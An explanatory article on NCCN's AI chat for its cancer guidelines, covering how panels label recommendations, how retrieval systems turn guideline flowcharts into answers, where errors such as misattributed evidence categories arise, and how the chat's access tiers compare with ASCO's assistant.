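# NCCN's AI chat for its cancer guidelines: how it works and how to judge its answers

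## The NCCN Guidelines and the AI chat released in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a non-profit alliance of US cancer centers, added an AI chat to the digital edition of its cancer guidelines. The NCCN Guidelines are recommendations for preventing, diagnosing and treating cancer, and for supportive care, which helps patients with symptoms and side effects. Panels of specialists write the guidelines and revise them through the year. Users of the chat ask questions and get answers in ordinary language. NCCN says the chat answers only from the guidelines and links each answer to the part of the guidelines it came from.

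The chat is part of the NCCN Guidelines Navigator, the interactive web version of the guidelines, which NCCN launched in June 2025. NCCN also sells a subscription, NCCN Guidelines Navigator Plus AI, that allows expanded use of the chat. The December release also brought some smaller additions: a history of past chats, printing, scrolling options, a way to send feedback, and continuing-education credit, which US clinicians collect to keep their licenses and certificates. When NCCN announced the Navigator in *Trusted Oncology Guidelines Get a Digital Makeover* (2025), it was already offering this kind of credit to people who consulted the guidelines in any format.

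Panel members vote on a recommendation and settle its wording, and someone who opens the guideline reads that wording where the panel placed it on the flowchart. The chat doesn't change the recommendations, but it writes new text about them for each question, and no panel has voted on that text. A doctor who acts on it is trusting both the panel's judgment and the software's account of that judgment, and one may be much more reliable than the other.

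### NCCN and the readers of its guidelines

NCCN issued its first guidelines in 1996, for eight tumor types, according to The ASCO Post's *2026 NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology*. By the time the Navigator launched, there were 88 guidelines. NCCN's *At a Glance* lists 63 guideline panels with more than 1,900 members, all from 33 leading cancer centers. Nearly all the members are volunteers with their own patients or laboratories. According to NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines*, its cancer guidelines cover 97% of the cancers that affect patients in the United States. Separate guidelines cover screening, prevention and supportive care.

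Each guideline is built around flowcharts, which NCCN calls algorithms. A flowchart starts from a diagnosis, branches on facts such as the stage of the tumor or the result of a gene test, and ends at one or more options. Each decision point or recommendation is a node, and the sequence of nodes that leads from a patient's facts to a recommendation is a path. A discussion text follows the flowcharts and explains the evidence, with references. The guideline also lists the panel's members and their financial interests.

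The best-known figure on use of the NCCN guidelines comes from NCCN's own survey, in which 95% of the US physicians surveyed reported using them in their practices. NCCN gives no sample size and does not explain how it chose the physicians, so the figure shows only that use is common. Readers downloaded the guidelines more than 15.1 million times in 2023. About 49% of registered users are professionals outside the United States, led by those in China and India. *Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines* (2020), an academic study, describes the guidelines as the most comprehensive and widely used standard in oncology for clinical care, reimbursement and quality improvement. Insurers consult them when deciding what to cover. There are also more than 70 versions for patients, written in plainer language.

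### How a panel makes a recommendation

NCCN's *Development and Update of Guidelines* sets out the procedure. Each member center has a representative on a steering committee, who appoints colleagues from the center to the panels, usually one per panel. Panels include a patient advocate and a primary care physician where possible. Panel members are unpaid.

Most changes come from a yearly review. Clinical experts at the member centers review the current guideline and comment where new data have changed the standard of care or how older data are interpreted. NCCN's staff search PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical articles, for key papers since the last update. Outsiders, including drug companies and insurers, can ask the panel to consider a topic if they write at least four weeks before it meets. The panel then meets, with at least half its members present, and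 discusses every comment. It votes on every outside request and on any substantive change that comes out of the discussion, such as a new therapy or a different order of treatments. *The Room Where It Happens* (Freedman-Cass, 2025) reports that NCCN's staff and the panel then update the flowcharts and the discussion text, the panel's leaders and then the full panel review the result, and NCCN posts it.

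Cancer research moves faster than an annual cycle, so panels also hold interim meetings, almost always by telephone or web, when a trial reports results or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug. The version numbers show how often the guidelines change. *Experts Unpack the Most Notable NCCN Guideline Changes Heading Into 2026* (Doherty, 2025) lists the colon and breast cancer guidelines at version 5.2025 at the end of November 2025, and the guideline for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, already at version 4.2026. Jaffer Ajani, who chairs the gastric cancer panel, told Doherty's magazine that NCCN "modifies guidelines almost instantly." He is an insider, but the version numbers support his general point. Panels also remove treatments. The ASCO Post reported that the kidney cancer panel dropped the drug pair axitinib and avelumab as an option in its 2026 guideline, so a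 chat working from the previous year's text could still offer it.

Two of the panels' working rules affect how to read the chat's answers. First, a panel may leave out situations that it expects in 5% of cases or fewer. NCCN intends the recommendations for the vast majority of patients in a given situation and does not call them exhaustive. If a patient's situation has been left out, a chat that answers only from the guidelines may have no basis for an answer, and it should tell the user so. Second, the order in which a guideline lists options has no meaning unless the panel specifies one. If a chat answer numbers the same drugs from one to five, a reader could easily assume the first is the best.

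Dues from the member centers pay for the guidelines. Freedman-Cass adds that NCCN uses no industry money in the process and bars company representatives from the meetings. Many panel members have ties to companies through research funding or consulting, and NCCN requires them to review and confirm their disclosures every six months. A member who has a stake in a drug's maker, or receives income from it, sits out both the discussion and the vote. The national lead investigator of a trial of that drug sits out the vote. Separately, NCCN's research program has awarded and managed $74.6 million in grants from major pharmaceutical companies. NCCN posts the panels' aggregate votes on its website, along with the outside requests.

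### The labels on a recommendation

Each recommendation has up to two labels. The category of evidence indicates how strong the evidence is and how much the panel agreed. The category of preference, which appears in only some guidelines, ranks the options.

| Category of evidence | Evidence | Panel vote in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level | At least 85% |
| 2A | Lower-level | At least 85% |
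| 2B | Lower-level | At least 50% but less than 85% |
| 3 | Any level | At least 25%, with major disagreement |

According to a footnote on the NCCN categories in *Prostate Cancer Biomarkers with a Focus on Galectin-3*, a review article, "high-level" evidence means at least one randomized phase III trial (a large late-stage trial that assigns patients to treatments by chance) or robust, high-quality meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. Lower-level evidence includes nearly everything else, down to clinical experience where no meaningful data exist. A treatment labeled 2A may therefore have several decent smaller trials behind it, or only the agreement of experienced doctors.

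Most recommendations are category 2A, which is also the default when a guideline shows no category. Read literally, the category definitions don't cover a treatment with high-level evidence and, say, 70% support. NCCN also states that all recommendations in the guidelines are considered appropriate, which seems inconsistent with category 3, defined as major disagreement about whether the treatment is appropriate.

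NCCN also labels options by preference. "Preferred" marks options with superior efficacy, safety and evidence and, when appropriate, affordability. "Other recommended" covers options that may be somewhat less effective or more toxic, that rest on less mature data, or that cost significantly more for similar outcomes. "Useful in certain circumstances" is for options for a select group of patients, which the guideline has to define.

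Melanoma, a skin cancer, gives an example with all three. For a patient whose melanoma has spread to the lymph nodes but is still within a surgeon's reach, the 2026 guideline puts drug treatment before the operation. The ASCO Post gives the options as follows:

- Preferred: ipilimumab plus nivolumab (category 1), or pembrolizumab.
- Other recommended: nivolumab alone, or nivolumab plus relatlimab.
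- Useful in certain circumstances: dabrafenib plus trametinib, for tumors with a BRAF V600 mutation, particularly when the tumor has to shrink before surgery.

Only one of the five options in the journalist's summary has an evidence category next to it. In the guideline, an option with no category is 2A by default, but a summary can omit a category that the guideline shows. Any paraphrase, including the chat's, can do the same. When an answer mentions no category, the reader cannot tell whether the panel left the node blank, meaning 2A, or the software omitted the category.

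The evidence category and the preference label are separate judgments, and a regimen can rank high on one and lower on the other. Doherty lists examples in both directions. In multiple myeloma, the combination of belantamab mafodotin, bortezomib and dexamethasone entered the guideline as category 1 for patients who have had two earlier treatments, but only as an "other recommended" regimen. In colon cancer, two chemotherapy combinations with the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab entered as preferred options after surgery for certain stage III tumors, but as category 2A. An answer that gives only one of the two labels is therefore incomplete.

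Labels also depend on the patient, so one treatment can have more than one label. For example, niraparib with abiraterone can be added to standard hormone therapy for metastatic prostate cancer with a BRCA2 mutation. According to The ASCO Post, the panel lists this combination as "useful in certain circumstances" for patients with many metastases and as category 2B for those with few. Labels change over time too. In kidney cancer, the same 2026 update raised ipilimumab plus nivolumab from category 2A to category 1 as a first treatment for the clear cell type, and lowered several combinations for use after immunotherapy from 2A to 2B.

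In the Navigator, the labels are on the flowchart. NCCN's *Guidelines Navigator FAQ*, which predates the chat, tells users to click "Category 1," "Category 2B" or "Category 3," or an E icon at the bottom of the page, to see the definitions. A P icon brings up the definitions for preference. Category 2A is not among the clickable labels, as one would expect of a default.

### From PDF to chat

The Navigator opened on 24 June 2025, after a test period that began with colon and prostate cancer. NCCN says it contains the same information as the PDFs in a format that users can search and click through. The PDFs remain available. NCCN planned to convert all 88 guidelines, and by December 2025 it had converted the breast cancer guideline and more than a dozen others.

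NCCN planned the chat from early on, writing in the launch announcement that it would add AI to make searching "even more conversational and intuitive." In November 2025, about a year before releasing its own chat, NCCN agreed to license the guidelines to OpenEvidence, which runs an AI platform for medical questions (The ASCO Post, *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform*). The chat released in December 2026 is in NCCN's own product, next to the flowcharts.

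Crystal Denlinger, NCCN's chief executive, is an oncologist who once chaired the panel on cancer survivorship. She called the Navigator "truly the future of cancer treatment guidance" and said that it made the guidelines easier to reach and use "without compromising any quality." She said the OpenEvidence agreement would bring clinicians trusted recommendations "grounded in source documentation and references." These are NCCN's claims about its own products. The claim about quality is easy to accept for the Navigator as it stood in 2025, since it showed the panels' text unchanged. It does not carry over to a chat that writes its own text, so someone has to compare the chat's answers with the guideline.

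### Large language models, retrieval and hallucination

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. It builds an answer a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of the question and the answer so far. Such models can reproduce much medical knowledge, but the guidelines keep changing after a model's training ends, and a model that relies only on its training has no source page to cite for a given sentence.

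Retrieval is the usual way to address both problems. Before the model answers, a search step finds relevant passages in a chosen source, here the guidelines, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. The source can be as current as its owner keeps it, and the software can link to the passages used. NCCN says its chat answers only from the guidelines and provides a link for each answer, which fits a language model with retrieval. This is an inference from the chat's described behavior, since the release doesn't explain the design.

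A hallucination is a statement by a model that is invented or contradicts its source. Crude hallucinations include drugs or trials that do not exist, but in a guideline tool, the ones that look ordinary are more worrying. Suppose a user asked about the melanoma patient above and a chat replied that nivolumab plus relatlimab was a preferred option before surgery. The guideline does list that combination for the patient, but not as a preferred option. A link would lead to the right page, but the reader would have to open it to find the error.

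The phrase "answers only from the guidelines" can mean two things. It can mean that the system searches nothing but the guidelines, which is a design choice NCCN would know about. It can also mean that every sentence in every answer agrees with the guidelines, which depends on how the system performs and can't be established by describing its design. Retrieval makes hallucination less likely, but a model can still misread a passage, merge two nodes that apply to different patients, or fill a gap from its training. The search step can also fetch the wrong passage, in which case the model may accurately report guidance meant for a different patient.

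### What NCCN left out of the release

NCCN does not name the model behind the chat in its December release. Models differ a lot in how well they follow a source, and their developers replace them often, so a hospital that tried the chat one month could not be sure it was using the same system the next. Without the name, nobody can look up how the model did when others tested it on medical tasks either.

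The release does not say how much use Plus AI subscribers get under "expanded" use. An occasional user can manage without knowing the limit, but a clinic that wants the chat available for every new patient needs to know when it will reach it.

The most important omission is a test of accuracy. A useful test would give the chat a few hundred realistic patient cases, have specialists compare each answer with the guideline, and report how often the chat gave a wrong option, missed a right one or changed a label. It would also include cases that the guidelines do not cover, to check whether the chat's answers make that clear. Few organizations are better placed to run such a test than NCCN, whose more than 1,900 panel members wrote the guidelines.

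## How guideline pages become an AI answer

The NCCN Guidelines use arrows, columns and footnotes to show which recommendation applies to which patient, and much of that information is lost when a program extracts the text from a PDF. NCCN may have avoided some of this loss, because it had already rebuilt many of its guidelines as structured data for the Navigator when it added the chat. NCCN hasn't described the chat's design, but other teams have described comparable systems in enough detail to show how guideline pages become answers and where errors enter.

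### What the Navigator adds to the PDF

The Navigator's software can follow the arrows between boxes in a flowchart, which are only drawn lines in a PDF. According to NCCN's description of the product, users select answers in the nodes, and the Navigator highlights the path that fits those answers. It can also hide the paths that don't fit, and an icon brings them back. Users can undo one selection, clear them all, or zoom out to see the whole flowchart.

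The Navigator had a search function long before it had a chat. The search completes a term as the user types, and quotation marks around the term restrict results to exact matches. Each result leads to a place in the flowchart. Filters gray out content that doesn't meet the criteria instead of removing it. According to NCCN's FAQ, search results that fall outside an active filter also appear in gray. A doctor can therefore see that an option exists and that it fails the filter. A written answer usually leaves such an option out, so the reader can't tell whether the software ruled it out or missed it.

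Footnotes open in a separate window. Clicking a footnote shows where it applies in the flowcharts, so the Navigator's data must record which nodes each footnote belongs to. NCCN says its own staff create and check this structured data.

The conversion started well before the Navigator. An undated NCCN pledge on sharing health data, written when the alliance had only 27 member centers, describes moving the guidelines into databases that link each concept to a controlled terminology, a fixed vocabulary in which each drug or diagnosis has one standard name. For years, outsiders got little benefit from this work. In November 2024, NCCN's *Developer API* page still offered companies the guidelines only as PDFs, although it offered several products derived from them, such as the lists of biomarker tests and recommended drugs, in formats that software can read directly. A company that wanted the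 flowcharts in that form had to reconstruct them from the pages.

NCCN has added cancers to the Navigator a few at a time. After colon and prostate cancer, *NCCN Updates* (2025) lists new versions for bladder cancer in July 2025, uterine and non-small cell lung cancer in August, and two more in September. A 2026 notice, reproduced in OncoDaily's *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Releases New 2026 Updates*, adds the guideline on inherited risk of colorectal, endometrial, esophageal and gastric cancer. It lists the testicular and uterine cancer updates in both formats, but lists no Navigator version of the update for myeloproliferative neoplasms, a group of blood cancers.

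These notices give no running total, so the December 2025 count of more than a dozen is only a minimum. In 2026 the Navigator apparently still did not include all 88 guidelines. Anyone asking about a less common cancer should check that the Navigator includes the guideline for that cancer before relying on the chat.

### What a flowchart loses as plain text

In *Why Are Cancer Guidelines Stuck in PDFs?*, Geiger, a software engineer who had worked with oncologists, describes how a doctor uses the breast cancer guideline. Each page has a flowchart, and codes such as BINV-6 link it to further pages. The doctor follows the flowcharts using the patient's facts until they either lead to a treatment or require information nobody has yet, such as whether the tumor makes too much of the protein HER2. In that case, the next step is a test.

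A recommendation in such a chart depends on the branches above it. The prostate cancer branch for niraparib with abiraterone is a good example. As a sketch, without the rest of the page, it looks like this:

- Metastatic prostate cancer with a BRCA2 mutation, treated with standard hormone therapy
  - Many metastases → add niraparib with abiraterone (useful in certain circumstances)
  - Few metastases → add niraparib with abiraterone (category 2B)

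Suppose a program extracts the text and cuts it into short passages. "Few metastases" might fall at the end of one passage and the drug names, with "category 2B," at the start of the next. A doctor then asks about a patient with many metastases. The search looks for niraparib, abiraterone and BRCA2, and it may well return the passage with the category 2B label because the drugs match. Nothing in that passage shows that it applies only to patients with few metastases. The model then reports the wrong label for this patient, even though it copied the label accurately from the right guideline.

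Footnotes can get lost in the same way. In a PDF, a raised letter connects a drug to a note elsewhere on the page, and the note may limit the drug to some patients. If the note ends up in a different passage that the model never receives, the model gets the recommendation without its conditions. The raised letter may remain at the end of the drug's name, but it doesn't contain the note's information.

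The number of branches makes the problem worse. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* describes a decision tree for breast cancer that has not spread to distant organs, which doctors at the Tenon hospital in Paris used routinely from 2007 to 2009. The tree has 69 clinical parameters and 2,305 possible paths. Early breast cancer has far fewer than 2,305 treatments, so many paths must end in the same drugs. A search for a drug's name can find all of those endings but provides no basis for choosing among them.

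*Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately software rebuilds a flowchart from a guideline document, comparing each result for one prostate guideline with an agreed reference version. The existing methods it tested recovered 78.1% of the nodes but only 16.1% of the arrows between them, and only 19.6% of the arrows they drew were correct. They therefore kept most of the recommendations but lost most of the logic that assigns them to patients.

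Their own method did much better. It first separates the pages with decisions from the pages of references and author lists. It then cuts the document where a block of decisions ends, looking one page ahead to avoid splitting a table, and records the points where each block begins and ends so that it can join the blocks afterwards. It recovered 93.8% of the nodes and 87.5% of the arrows. But only 69.0% of the arrows it drew were right, and the rest led to the wrong place or had the wrong condition. The test covered only one guideline, and other layouts could be easier or harder.

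Geiger got a similar impression from a quicker attempt. He had a language model read the breast cancer PDF a few pages at a time and store what it found as linked nodes, with their footnotes and references attached. After a few hours of work he had 271 nodes, which he estimated were 70–80% accurate, and he thought human review would make them reliable. *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines* used this kind of review. It modeled NCCN and Dutch guidelines as decision trees and had the holders of both guidelines approve every tree.

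NCCN owns its guidelines, and if its staff check every connection in the Navigator, they should catch most errors of this kind. This is an advantage over a company that starts from the PDF. But the chat benefits only if it uses those connections, and a system can have excellent structured data and still give the model disconnected pieces of text.

### Where to cut the document

Most retrieval systems can't give the model a whole set of guidelines for every question, so they divide the documents into pieces and look for the few that are relevant. Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, compared several ways of dividing the documents. They collected 26 guidelines in English and Chinese, totaling 3,619 pages, from NCCN and eight other collections. They wrote 199 clinical questions whose answers were at known places in those pages.

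The crudest method cut the text every 500 characters, with a 50-character overlap between pieces. Their own method split the text by its layout. Each table row became a piece with its column headers attached, so that a dose stayed with the heading that explained it. Paragraphs stayed with their section headings, and those with a grade such as "Category 1" became separate pieces. For the NCCN flowcharts, a model that can read images turned each chart into text. Each arrow then became one piece, with the boxes before and after it and any condition on the arrow.

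When the search combined meaning and keywords (a method explained below), the right page was among the first five results for 80.4% of the questions with the 500-character pieces and 87.9% with the layout-based pieces. Whole pages did about as well, at 88.9%, but the model would have had to read almost four times as much text. Searching pictures of the pages with a visual model did far worse, at 49.7%.

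Lin and Du also tried simply cutting the text at its headings, which needs no table or flowchart processing. This found the right page for 87.4% of the questions, and it did slightly better than their own method when they limited all methods to the same amount of text. So most of the gain in finding the right page comes from cutting at the headings. The more elaborate pieces are useful because they can point to a row or an arrow on the page, which matters a great deal to a doctor checking an answer.

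Finding the exact spot was harder. The layout-based method put the right table row, paragraph or flowchart step in the first five results for 54.3% of the questions. It did so for 74.7% of questions about tables, but only 2 of the 15 about flowcharts (13.3%). Lin and Du explain that they had converted only the English NCCN guideline's flowcharts, so the search had little chance of finding the right step in the others. The result shows how poorly search performs on unconverted flowcharts, but 15 questions are too few to tell much about how well a finished system would do on NCCN's charts.

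One of their failures involved a kind of question doctors often ask, a comparison of drug options for nonsquamous and squamous non-small cell lung cancer. The NCCN guideline treats these two types in separate arms of the flowchart. No single piece of text covered both arms, and the search never found the page. Someone who wants to compare two groups of patients may do better to ask about each group separately. In another case, the recommendation on chemotherapy after an operation that removed the whole tumor was inside a long section, and the search ranked it only 22nd.

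Storing each arrow as a separate piece can also lose conditions from earlier steps, a problem the test didn't measure. In the prostate example, the piece "few metastases → add niraparib with abiraterone (category 2B)" would fix the error described above, but the BRCA2 mutation is one step higher, in a different piece. Lin and Du attach the flowchart's title to each arrow, but a title rarely contains every condition that leads to the arrow. A safer piece would contain the node and the full path to it. NCCN could produce such pieces from the Navigator's data, since the Navigator already highlights these paths on the screen.

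### From the question to the written answer

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) published the settings of a complete system that answers questions from the German mouth cancer guideline, a 156-page PDF. They built it to test several language models with and without access to the guideline, and the models invented far fewer statements when they had access. The system's steps are typical of current systems, but NCCN's chat may work differently.

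First, the software splits the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 300 English words. It takes the document's structure into account when choosing where to split. Each passage shares 64 tokens with the next, so a sentence at the boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in at least one of them. Shorter passages make the search more precise but are more likely to separate a recommendation from its conditions.

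Second, a model called bge-m3 turns every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even when they have few words in common. The software embeds the guideline passages once and stores the results, then embeds each question when it arrives.

Third, the software compares the question's numbers with those of every passage. The measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space and looks at the angle between two arrows:

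similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first arrow × length of the second)

With only two numbers per text, a question might be (3, 4), one passage (4, 3) and another (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5. The first passage scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the second 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60, so the first ranks higher. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more.

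Similarity of meaning is an imprecise way to choose guideline passages. Passages on HER2-positive and HER2-negative breast cancer cover the same disease and protein in mostly the same words, so their embeddings can be close together even though the treatments differ.

Fourth, a keyword search runs alongside, using a formula called BM25 that gives a passage points for each word of the question it contains. Rare words earn more points than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less, and long passages get no advantage just for having more words. Keyword search is good at finding exact terms, such as a gene's name, but bad at synonyms. A question about Keytruda won't match a passage that uses only the drug's generic name, pembrolizumab.

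The fifth step merges the two lists. The software can't simply add up the scores, because a cosine similarity is never above 1 and a BM25 score can be 5 or 30. It therefore ignores the scores and uses only the positions, with a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = sum of 1/(60 + rank)

The sum runs over the lists in which the passage appears. Some examples:

| Rank by meaning | Rank by keywords | Calculation | Score |
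|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/61 + 1/65 | 0.0318 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 | 0.0323 |
| 1 | not in the list | 1/61 | 0.0164 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/110 + 1/110 | 0.0182 |

The passage that ranks second in both lists narrowly beats the one that ranks first and fifth because the formula adds 60 to each rank. Without the 60, the first-and-fifth passage would win, scoring 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 against 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.0. Adding 60 makes the top places nearly equal in value, so a passage gains more from ranking fairly well in both searches than from ranking first in only one.

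The last two rows show a drawback of combining the lists this way. A passage that is first on one list but missing from the other ranks below a passage that is 50th on both, if the lists are that long. For example, a question may name a rare mutation that only one passage mentions. The keyword search puts that passage first, but if the search by meaning misses it, many mediocre passages can rank above it.

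Merging doesn't always help, either. Lin and Du used the same formula, also with 60. For their 500-character pieces, adding keyword search to the search by meaning raised the share of questions with the right page in the first five results from 78.9% to 80.4%. For their layout-based pieces, it lowered the share from 90.9% to 87.9%. The attached headings already supplied most of the information needed for the search by meaning, and adding the weaker keyword results made the merged results worse.

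Sixth, the software reranks the top 20 passages from the merged list and drops the rest, however relevant they are. A second model processes the question together with each passage and rates how well they match. This is a more careful check than comparing embeddings, because a passage's embedding is computed before the question is asked. Reranking is also much slower, so systems usually apply it only to a short list.

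Finally, the software gives the language model the question and the five best passages, and the model writes an answer from them. Five passages of 400 tokens are about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages out of 156. The model doesn't receive the rest, so if an exception to a rule is in the sixth passage, the answer will include the rule without the exception and still look complete.

Vollmer and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to 0.2. At this low but nonzero setting, the same question can get somewhat different answers. They asked each question three times and logged every passage the software retrieved. When an answer is wrong, a reviewer can use the log to see whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it. A user of a finished product normally sees only the answer and its links.

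The German guideline is probably an easier source than NCCN's. Its recommendations are numbered and graded, and a 400-token passage can often hold a complete recommendation. A node in an NCCN flowchart may contain only a drug's name and a footnote letter, and the conditions for using the drug can be several boxes or pages away.

### Systems that keep more of the guideline together

Some teams retrieve whole guideline pages instead of cutting them into passages. In *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Personalized Breast Cancer Treatment Plans* (2025), the system stores each page of the NCCN guideline as structured text. A language model reads the patient's description and picks the relevant page titles from a list. The software then fetches the full pages for a second model, which writes the treatment plan. A drug and its branch stay together as long as they are on the same page.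 But the first model has to pick every page that the patient's path crosses, using only the titles.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a search that ranks summaries of a guideline's sections instead of their full text. The software divides the guideline by its table of contents, and a model writes a summary of about 250 characters for each section. One section in the paper's example, on dangerously high blood pressure, has 5,405 characters and three tables, so its summary is less than a twentieth as long. The summary works for a question about the section's main subject, but if the answer depends on a detail in one of the tables, the summary may not indicate that the section contains it.

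NCCN's guidelines also send readers from page to page with notes such as "see page …". *GAPS* (2025), a test for medical AI, rebuilt the NCCN guideline for non-small cell lung cancer as a tree of topics. It kept these references, partly by using the links in the PDF and partly by having a model interpret the wording. Without them, a path stops at the bottom of a page, and a model may mistake the last box there for the end of the path.

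*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a system for blood cancers that gives the model the full case and the complete flowchart for the patient's disease. The model must list the flowchart nodes it followed to reach its recommendation. Supplying the whole flowchart removes the need to search within it, along with the errors that search can cause. The model writes the list of nodes itself, so the list can be wrong, but a doctor can trace it on the chart in a minute or two, much faster than working out the path from scratch. The developers intend this mode for newly diagnosed patients with standard risk, whose treatment follows a clearly defined path.

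### What "answers only from the guidelines" can mean

A developer can limit a chat to one source in at least four ways, and can combine them. NCCN has not published which ones its chat uses.

The simplest is a restricted search, in which the software looks only in the guidelines, as the system of Vollmer and colleagues looked only in a single PDF. This controls what the model receives, but not what it adds from its training. In that experiment, the models got the same standing instructions with and without the guideline passages. The instructions were to refer to current guidelines and scientific evidence, and they did not restrict the models to the passages. Keeping the instructions the same was a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but a company that built a product this way could not promise answers from the guideline alone.

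A developer who wants to promise that answers come only from the guidelines will usually instruct the model to use only the passages provided. Models follow such instructions most of the time, but they can't follow them literally because interpreting the passages requires outside knowledge. If a doctor asks about Keytruda, the model has to draw on its training to identify the drug as pembrolizumab. The developer wants the model to use that knowledge, but not a dose it learned from an old trial, and it is hard to write an instruction that separates the two in every case.

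The software can also check the answer before the user sees it. *Verifiable by Construction* examines one method, which requires the model to support each claim with an exact quotation. A simple program can then check that the quoted words are in the guideline, which will catch every invented quotation. Another method is to have a second model review the answer. The breast cancer tool does this with a checklist of aspects of care, and the second model should detect any that the plan leaves out. The checklist tests for completeness, so a plan could cover every item and still get one wrong.

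The last way is to refuse when the guidelines have no answer. The guidelines assistant from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) does this and also uses only ASCO's own documents. In The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*, one of the people behind the assistant says they designed it to tell users when it has no answer.

Refusing is hard because a similarity search ranks all the passages and so always finds something. The developer must set a minimum score or have the model check whether the passages answer the question. The chat will refuse questions that the guideline does answer if the standard is too strict, and will answer from a passage about a somewhat different patient if it is too lax. For a patient in a rare situation that a panel has left out, the closest passage will look very similar, because it will be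 about the same cancer, perhaps at the same stage and with the same drugs.

A misreading can still pass all four measures. Suppose the search for the earlier patient with prostate cancer and many metastases returns the passage for patients with few metastases. The software has searched only the guidelines, and the model uses only the text it received, quoting the drug names and "category 2B" exactly. The program finds the quotation in the guideline and approves it. Nothing triggers a refusal, because the passage covers these drugs in this cancer. The doctor gets the wrong category, along with a working link to the prostate cancer guideline.

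Catching this error requires checking whether the patient meets the conditions on the branch. The model can do this if it receives each node with its full path, and a reader can do it if the link opens the flowchart at the right node with the branches above it visible. The Navigator's data should make both possible, but NCCN has not said whether the model receives the path.

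## Choosing a way to put questions to cancer guidelines

Doctors can ask questions about cancer treatment using NCCN's AI chat, a similar assistant from ASCO, or a commercial platform such as OpenEvidence, which searches guidelines together with journal articles. Software makers can also connect their own AI applications to the guidelines. The options differ in what they search, what they cost and who may use them. Many people, especially outside the United States, can't use all of them.

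### NCCN's access levels

The Navigator requires a free NCCN account. Every user gets two chat sessions a month, and US clinicians with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the ten-digit number that identifies a health care provider in billing and other records, get more. Plus AI, a paid subscription, is the next tier up.

Two sessions a month may be enough for a patient, who could use one before a first appointment and the other when the test results arrive. They are not enough for regular clinical work. A doctor who sees ten new patients a month could use the chat for only two of them, and would have no sessions left for patients whose cancer has returned. The number of questions that fit in a session also matters, so it makes sense to collect the patient's test results before starting one.

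The allowance is also too small for a proper trial of the chat. Suppose a hospital outside the United States wanted to test it on 200 patient cases, each in a fresh session so that one case couldn't influence the next. At two sessions a month, one person would need more than eight years. Twenty colleagues could do it in five months, but each would need their own account, because under NCCN's *End User License Agreement*, as it stood in early 2025, each registration is for one person and users may not share theirs.

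Patients, their families, students and most researchers without a clinical license get only two free sessions. So do clinicians outside the United States, who are probably the largest professional group with this limit, since about half of NCCN's registered users are professionals abroad. They have to pay for more sessions, even if they treat the same cancers from the same guidelines as their American colleagues.

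NCCN sells subscriptions through its online store. In May 2025, before Plus AI existed, it charged one user $109 a year for Flash Updates, which are notices of changes to its content, and $679 a year for its compendium of drugs and biologics. The compendium of biomarker tests cost $279. These prices give a rough idea of what NCCN charges individuals, but Plus AI could cost more or less. A buyer should ask NCCN for the current price and session limit, because a low limit may make the subscription poor value for a busy clinic.

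NCCN held a one-day summit on AI in cancer care in Washington on 9 September 2025. Stearns (2025), in *The Evolving AI Landscape in Cancer Care*, reported that some participants saw significant cost barriers to many AI tools. They worried that smaller cancer centers, without the budget of a large hospital, would fall further behind.

NCCN's access levels partly address this concern. US doctors with an NPI qualify for the larger allowance whether they work in a small practice or at a famous center. The levels help hospitals abroad with small budgets much less. Participants also complained that they didn't know which models these tools used, which is now true of NCCN's chat too.

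Few of the other AI tools available to patients suit questions about treatment. According to *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026), caregivers increasingly use general chatbots for referrals, scheduling and forms, where the benefit is more immediate than in treatment decisions. Some open-source cancer tools rank treatments by the genetics of a tumor, but open-source tools lack regulatory clearance and raise concerns about what happens to patients' data. For a patient who wants to know what the guideline recommends, NCCN's two free sessions are probably a better start. The chat draws on text written for specialists, so the patient versions of the guidelines are useful alongside it.

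### ASCO's assistant

ASCO and Google Cloud (2025) launched the ASCO Guidelines Assistant on 21 May 2025, a month before NCCN opened the Navigator. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and uses Gemini models, so users at least know the model family. They can ask follow-up questions, and every answer has a reference.

The assistant's best feature is how it displays its sources. When a user clicks a reference, the guideline opens in a second panel with the supporting text highlighted in yellow. Clifford Hudis, ASCO's chief executive, told The ASCO Post that users should always click the references. The display also includes the date of the guideline's last update, as he explained in The ASCO Post's *Clifford A. Hudis, MD, FASCO, FACP, on ASCO Guidelines Assistant* (2025). A doctor can then see whether the text is older than an important trial.

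Highlighting probably works better for ASCO's guidelines than it would for NCCN's. ASCO publishes its guidelines as journal articles, and a written recommendation often names the patients it applies to. In a flowchart, NCCN would have to highlight the whole path to show which patients a recommendation covers.

Hudis said that soon after the launch, some users pointed out places where the assistant's answers fell short, but he gave no examples or error rate. ASCO asks for feedback on every interaction, and he expected the assistant to improve as a result. In its launch announcement, Google Cloud had promised a tool that "removes the accuracy concerns often associated with publicly available AI tools." The users' complaints suggest that restricting the source didn't remove those concerns, though without numbers it's unclear how much it reduced them.

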